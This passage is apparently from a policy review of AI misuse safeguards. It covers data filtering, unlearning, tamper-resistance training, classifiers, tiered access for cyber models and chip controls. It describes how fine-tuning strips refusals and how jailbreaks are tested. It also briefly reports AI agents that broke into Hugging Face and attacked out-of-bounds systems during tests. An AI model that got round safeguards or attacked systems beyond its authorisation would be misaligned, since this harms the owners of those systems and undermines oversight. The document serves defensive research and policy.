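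The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and passed the filter. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, could then classify the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

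The strictest version did not use the classifier and removed every document that the term search had flagged, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions whose answers other models could guess from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which they never saw the answer choices side by side. They showed no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension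 and general knowledge outside biology.

The team then attacked its models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid those methods, had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

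Filtering facts out of the training data did not stop models from using those facts when the prompt supplied them. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A filtered model connected to a search tool could therefore still use dangerous information that it retrieved. Adding a second defence after training blocked this, but none of the team's defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

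The team also trained the models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These were small models, and the team did not train them to compete with others of their size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, would need stricter filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence from experiments by Rathi and Radford, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

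In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. While training a model on filtered text, they repeatedly paused to adjust its weights in the opposite direction from normal training, making it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medical research papers as a harmless stand-in for that subject. To bring a billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The method also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, although this trade-off improved as the models grew. The comparison measures how well a model predicts medical text, not whether it could help someone do harm.

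### Unlearning after training

Developers have to decide what to filter out of the training data before an expensive training run, whereas unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, so they can apply it much later and at far lower cost.

The developer prepares one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. One common approach, which RMU and several other methods use, changes the weights so that the model's internal response to the first set looks like random noise, while its response to the second set stays the same. In principle, the model can then no longer interpret the dangerous text.

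RMU works quite well before an attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested it on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model's score on the biological threat questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to chance, while its score on other subjects dropped by only 1.5 percentage points. But after fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the score on the threat questions rose to 64.9% on average. Another unlearning method did only slightly better, at 61.3%.

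The model recovered the knowledge too quickly to have learned it from scratch. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found that unlearning methods often leave the information in the model, where it is easy to recover. Circuit breaking, the defence that O'Brien and colleagues combined with filtering, works similarly and also failed quickly. It scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, which is why it could stop the model from using an abstract in the prompt.

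### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR (tampering attack resistance) to make unlearning last. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model so that the attack fails.

The process starts with a model that has already undergone unlearning. In each round, the developer simulates 64-step attacks on it, checks how well the attacked versions handle the dangerous subject, and then changes the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. They treated each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because calculating exactly how each change in the original weights affects the end of an attack would take too much computing.

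The training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

Loss = λ<sub>TR</sub> × average of L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ)) + λ<sub>retain</sub> × L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L<sub>TR</sub> is low if the attacked model is still bad at the dangerous subject. L<sub>retain</sub> is low if the model before the attack still predicts harmless text well and processes it internally much as the original model did. The two λ values set how much each part counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues counted resistance four times as much as retained ability.

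The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues used negative entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible next words, so minimising its negative pushes the attacked model's predictions to stay spread out. This eventually held throughout the simulated attacks. An obvious alternative is the negative of the attacker's prediction error, so that training makes this error as large as possible. With that loss, the model learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered.

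In tests, a model protected with TAR averaged 35.2% on the biological questions after an attack, compared with 64.9% for RMU. This protection lowered scores on other subjects by about 13 percentage points. Protecting against misuse in chemistry and cybersecurity lowered them by about 12 and 8 points. TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Some attacks that differed from the simulated ones also worked better against TAR, which is a serious weakness when the attacker can choose the method.

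### How claims of durability fail

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, re-examined TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise. The RepNoise developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, software and data, but shuffled the order of the examples and ran each attack five times. In two attack settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. TAR also failed in some repeated runs.

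An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, so a good average result is not enough. Qi and colleagues also got very different results when they ran the same attack with different software, slightly changed its settings, or changed the format of the test questions. They recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, as makers of safes do. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with specified tools for 15 minutes.

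The more recent *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same problem. Three runs of one attack on RepNoise gave harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, where lower is better. The paper compares RepNoise with a new method, BECON, which scored between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise would have seemed the better defence to anyone who saw only the first run.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test to make such results comparable. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, making 40 attempts to find the best settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because careless tampering can also ruin a model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and convincing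 compliance). All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

Using a larger model did not help either. In a smaller trial, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 after an attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the model it defended scored only 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format caused part of that drop, but wrong answers caused most of it.

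Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. In the best case, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore help against accidental damage, or against a user who gives up quickly. The study's main gap is that it did not test models with filtered training data.

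Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, but in other researchers' tests, the best methods applied after training last only several hundred. That is a good reason to wait for outside tests of filtering too.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also estimate how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero while keeping its general abilities, then trained it to be as capable as possible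 in biology and cybersecurity.

The altered model generally performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing.

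According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

This was a much more demanding test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies only to a model from mid-2025. Also, if every developer judges its release only by how much it adds to existing open-weight models, those models could become dangerous through a series of small steps.

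The same study provides some evidence that weak filtering is ineffective. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut the biology data in this way. This result is weak evidence about the thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, since half of a large dataset may still be enough to learn from.

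The table compares the attacks on each type of model safeguard. The scores are not directly comparable between rows because the researchers used different models and tests.

| Model safeguard | Tampering budget | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Less than $200 of computing | Very little, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* |
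| Refusal training, gpt-oss | At least $1 million of computing for all the fine-tuning | Almost no refusals; general ability intact (Wallace and colleagues) |
| Unlearning with RMU | Mostly 500 steps | Very little: the biology score recovered from 31.2% to 64.9%, against 70.5% without a defence (Tamirisa and colleagues) |
| TAR, tested by its developers | Mostly 500 steps, 26 kinds of attack | Most of the protection: a biology score of 35.2% on average (Tamirisa and colleagues) |
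| TAR, tested by others | 1,000 steps, repeated five times | Failed in some runs (Qi and colleagues) |
| Refusals in 21 models, five with added defences | Nine kinds of attack, 40 attempts each | No model held against all the attacks (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Filtered training data (6.9 billion parameters) | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance, unless the attacker also supplied the missing text (O'Brien and colleagues) |

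### What developers do in practice

Developers of leading open-weight models mostly rely on refusal training, although it is the easiest model safeguard to remove. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The technical reports for most others do not mention tampering tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that Meta generally does not publish measurements of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Some companies may run such tests without publishing the results, but then outsiders cannot check them.

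Researchers broadly agree that developers should do more to prevent misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Governments have put little pressure on developers to follow this advice. A 2024 report by the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later.

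Filtering is more common, but companies disclose little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data. None had said exactly what they removed, how much, or how they knew the filtering had worked.

Developers of specialised biological models have been more specific about what they leave out of training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Those of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Nobody had tested how well this kind of filtering survives fine-tuning until the 2026 study of protein models.

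### Whether filtering buys useful time

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available, and the Singapore Consensus cites its more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after training. Much of this support comes from *Deep Ignorance*, and two of that study's main authors also led the 2026 paper, so the sources are less independent than they seem. Glarou and Jaggi, and Rathi and Radford, provide separate support, but from smaller models.

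The delay is trivial in computing time. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run several thousand.

They argue that the delay could be useful because an attacker would struggle to assemble the training data. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, cost more than $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to assemble good training material, and that truly hazardous material would be harder to get. They also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects an attack's success.

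This makes a delay plausible for a small group without trained biologists. The delay would matter much less to a government or a well-funded laboratory, which could hire the experts. It may also be short for everyone else, because if one person restores the missing knowledge and publishes the altered weights, others can download them, as they already do with models modified to stop refusing harmful requests.

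An attacker might avoid fine-tuning by putting the relevant documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right documents could simply read them, so the model would add little. I find this only partly convincing, because a novice may need help understanding a paper as well as finding it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices, and that models that know a subject may likewise search it better. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful than a knowledgeable model with the same tool. To their knowledge, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

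The case for filtering is much weaker for dual-use skills such as coding. A filter can find the small share of documents that contain knowledge about a particular pathogen, but the skills needed to break into a computer overlap heavily with those needed to write and protect software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and the available evidence is inconclusive. TAR lowered scores on cybersecurity questions, but multiple-choice results are weak evidence of whether a model can write working attack code. A filter strict enough to remove hacking ability would probably remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers, so few developers would accept it.

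Filtering also seems to do little about a model's general willingness to cause harm. When other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge.

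Filtering training data also burdens legitimate research, but nobody seems to have measured this burden well. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents because they contained terms such as "pathogen", and the team's claim that nothing was lost covers only abilities unrelated to the filtered subject. A virologist working on vaccines would probably find the filtered model less useful. The same is probably true of Evo 2, because the viruses excluded from its training data include those that cause human disease. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to remove fewer harmless documents, but even a perfect classifier would have to exclude some material that both a vaccine developer and an attacker could use.

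Researchers can get around the gap by supplying the documents themselves or fine-tuning the model on their own data. Both methods are fairly cheap for a university laboratory, but an attacker with the same documents can also use them. The provider of a hosted model could ease this problem by giving only trusted users access to the missing material, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control who adds it back.

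## Safeguards on hosted AI models and on chips

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can check every request, close accounts, and give trusted customers more access than the public. In tests, these controls have blocked nearly all attempts to get dangerous help, but they stop working if the weights leave the servers. Chip makers could keep narrower control over the hardware that runs AI models, although most methods for doing so are still proposals.

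### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that reads a conversation and estimates whether it contains forbidden content. Attackers try to get past it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make the model answer anyway. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each of which works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

The AI company Anthropic described its first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real user requests, which made it hard to use in practice.

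Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's cheaper successor. It judges each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. A "probe" does the first check. This is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model calculates anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores:

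final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer. A false alarm from the probe leads to a second check before any refusal.

Anthropic asked testers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if the method got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

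| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no method that got answers to all eight questions. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone.

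The refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and the rate of false refusals is lower if some of the blocked requests were harmful. If the system in the first row added 23% to computing costs, as the 2025 version did, the final one would add less than 1%.

The evidence that the final system is also more secure is weaker. At the first system's rate, testers would have found three or four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

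### One model at two levels of restriction

Requests about cybersecurity are harder to filter than requests about chemical weapons, because a company testing its own systems asks for much the same help as an attacker. Anthropic therefore offers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on 1 September 2026. They have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these classifiers for vetted users.

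When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answers instead. The public therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's capabilities on cybersecurity tasks. With its model safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials on an outdated version of Firefox. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so real attacks would be harder.

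Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, they produced an exploit by combining its output with that of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but a developer's classifiers cannot monitor what a user does with another company's model.

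The classifiers also block some harmless work. At the June launch of the first two of these models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the classifiers were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did, but more than the less capable Opus 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites a footnote in Anthropic's results that reports a 5.1-point drop due to the classifiers on Terminal-Bench, a general test of computer tasks.

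Mythos 5.1 already has a successor. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offers the new version to vetted security teams and life scientists.

### Access tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged its access programmes for security work into one with three tiers, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and investigating break-ins. Companies, universities and some individual researchers can apply.
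- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test. Only organisations can apply, and the classifiers still block the most dangerous actions, such as deploying ransomware.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software, and the US government helps to vet them.

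Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the result without any model safeguards:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
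| No model safeguards | None | 67.6% |

Red Team customers therefore get essentially the model's full ability on these challenges. Protection against misuse of their access depends mostly on whether Anthropic has vetted the right people and whether those people keep their accounts secure, neither of which the test measured.

Refusing everyone would also hinder defenders. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for trusted defenders, found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to a survey of some partners reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

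OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, starting with some cybersecurity customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. The public version refuses to write working exploits, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, and security professionals can apply for wider access through a programme called Daybreak. The programme has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced and offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

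In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for authorised security research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that it went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, whose requests must by default come from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend it to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. It also gave more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

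Vetting customers does not help if the model attacks something they never authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Cyber by surrounding its assigned target with easily hacked systems that were out of bounds. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the out-of-bounds systems in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, it never attacked them, although OpenAI ran the test itself.

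### Monitoring accounts

Someone can spread misuse over many conversations that each look harmless, so developers also keep records. Anthropic stores conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic says it will not train models on them. OpenAI monitors the full sequence of actions whenever an outside customer's Astra session uses tools. Security firms that use OpenAI's restricted models for clients cannot pass on their access and must meet conditions that can include identity checks and logging, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

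These records are sensitive because a security team's conversations may describe flaws it has not yet fixed. Some regulated businesses also need providers to keep no records. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, organisations that already have permission to use its top models without data retention can join the access programme on the same terms. This protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if one of them misuses the model.

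Customers also have to trust the developer's motives. iTnews reports that Fable 5 launched with a control that made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing one. Unlike the other classifiers, this control did not notify the user.

### What a chip can prove or refuse

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping the chips through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shipments of up to 10,000 chips and an export control agency with too few resources to trace them.

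Location verification would help find missing chips. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. A chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur but is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply to make the chip look closer. Delays make a chip look further away, however, so a slow network could make an honest customer fail the test.

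Secure boot makes a chip check the manufacturer's digital signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, before running it. The other measures depend on this check because without it, an owner could install firmware that gives false reports.

A chip with metering would keep a signed record of how much computing it had done. An inspector could compare the records with what a company had declared, much as the IAEA uses instruments inside a nuclear plant to check a country's declarations. The records would not show what the computing was for.

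Offline licensing would go further by making the chip stop or slow down after a set time or amount of computing unless its owner installed a new signed licence. The limit would work without an internet connection, so a smuggler could not avoid it by keeping the chip offline.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it misses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A chip with a known identity is within a certain distance | Who uses the chip remotely; why a chip does not answer | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chip; under debate in Congress |
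| Secure boot | The chip started with approved firmware | Flaws in the approved firmware | In commercial use |
| Metering | How much computing the chip did | The purpose of the computing | Proposed |
| Offline licensing | The chip has a valid licence to run | What the licence holder does with it | Proposed |

Physical tampering threatens all four, because the owner has the chip for years and can take it apart. An attacker could extract its secret key and make another device answer in its place, or disable the licence check and run the chip without limit. Tamper-resistant packaging can make these attacks expensive. That may be enough against a smuggler who would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips, but a government laboratory could look for a flaw that all of them share.

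A software update could add location checks to some existing chips, since the H100 can already prove its identity. But a smuggler would have no reason to install the update, and licensing would not affect chips built without support for it. These gaps would shrink only as older chips wore out or became too slow to be worth using.

### Chip legislation

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make it a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026.

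News reports differ on what the committee approved. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from supporters in Congress, says that the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it accepts some existing security practices instead. If the ZDNet Korea report is right, the bill might not change the chips much.

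By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips, as Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports.

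The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which requires no change to the hardware. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It could help trace existing chips as well as new ones, provided someone with inside knowledge comes forward.

### Security and privacy objections

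Any function that lets an outsider control a chip also gives hackers a target. If they stole the key that signs licences, they could license smuggled chips, and a flaw in the licence check might let them shut down the data centres of a hospital or an army. Location verification is easier to defend against this objection than licensing, because it needs only a signed answer and no power to switch anything off, whereas licensing works by stopping the chip.

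Location reports could reveal where a company or a foreign government keeps its computers, and detailed metering could reveal what it is working on. Designers can limit this by having chips report only a rough distance or a total amount of computing. Foreign customers would still have to trust the manufacturer and the American government to ask for nothing more, and those who don't might buy chips from another country. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

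### If the weights leave the servers

Classifiers, account monitoring and access tiers all run on the developer's systems, so they would not restrict someone who stole the weights. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, a stolen copy of the public model would have all the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The copy would still have its refusal training, but that is easy to undo. OpenAI strengthened the encryption of its saved model copies before launching Astra, and all its other restrictions depend on that kind of security.

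A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training another model on many of the original model's answers. Anthropic has a classifier to detect this.

Chip controls would still apply after a theft of model weights, since the thief needs hardware to run the model, but they would do little to prevent its use. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the thief could use old chips or rent new ones legally. A location check or a meter would not detect that the model was stolen.

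The restrictions on a hosted model also lose much of their value if another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, because an attacker could download that one instead. The restrictions would then have given vetted customers only a head start in fixing their software.

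## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Access controls on hosted models give defenders more time, much as low-enriched fuel did against states without enrichment plants. Nuclear experience is also a fairly good guide to controlling AI chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. It is a poor guide to controlling released model weights, because anyone can copy them and their danger is harder to measure than uranium enrichment.

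### Published arguments for and against the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about treaties, strategy or regulators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding controls on AI.

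The works relevant to design mostly compare chips with uranium. According to Hatz's summary, Sastry and colleagues think governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are tangible and their supply chain is concentrated. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Sastry and colleagues also see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights. Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if inspectors focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

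O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is modeled on Atoms for Peace. It proposes that participating states regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from outsiders. Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent, since it spread highly enriched uranium that governments are still retrieving. Exported chips would pose a shorter-lived risk because they become obsolete.

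Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that permitted AI systems should be technically distinguishable from restricted ones. Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing complex technology took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. This finding is relevant to proposals for an AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

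Many critics object to an "IAEA for AI". Stewart points out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that non-state groups develop much of it. Kaushik argues that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Cha argues, as do Law and Ho, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material because it is diffuse and changes quickly.

These objections are much stronger against controls on weights than controls on chips. Kaushik's is also somewhat weaker when AI is compared with civilian reactors, which have peaceful uses of their own. Hatz replies to the critics that people can still learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI if they work out why it would fail.

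### Material moves, but weights multiply

Moving nuclear material takes it away from its previous holder. Libya had no highly enriched uranium left after the last of it was shipped out in 2009, and a theft of plutonium leaves a shortfall that inspectors may find. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no shortfall to look for. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws a similar contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and models, which spread cheaply after release.

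Removing the material was the most dependable nuclear measure. It has no equivalent for a released AI model, so any comparable measure has to come before release.

The closest nuclear parallel to released model weights may be the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan copied, which also spread without leaving anything missing from an inventory. But Khan's customers still had to build an enrichment plant, while someone who downloads a model can rent the hardware to run it.

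Chips are more like uranium because each chip can be in only one country at a time. Governments can therefore keep a meaningful inventory of them, although people can use a chip remotely from abroad.

### No equivalent of the 20% line

Two governments can measure the same uranium sample and agree whether it is enriched below 20%. The uranium also stays at that enrichment until someone processes it. An AI model's measured danger depends on the test, the computing budget and the tools around the model, and users can improve those tools after release.

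*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In 41 tasks that involved writing browser exploits, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control of the target, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, however, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

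A limit based on the exploit test could have classed Kimi K3 as safe to release, while one based on the network attack might not have. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies. This gives people another reason to disagree about where to set a limit.

Some AI policy proposals depend on a limit like the 20% enrichment line that separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an advocacy paper, proposes letting American AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly release capable open-weight models. Each model would first have to pass independent risk evaluations, so someone would have to decide what counts as passing. An agreed threshold could still be useful, as the 20% line was, but developers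 would have more room to dispute each result.

Hickey's idea of distinguishable systems has a similar difficulty. Low-enriched and highly enriched uranium are measurably different, but the same model weights can find a software flaw whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in the controls around them.

### The cost of undoing a protection

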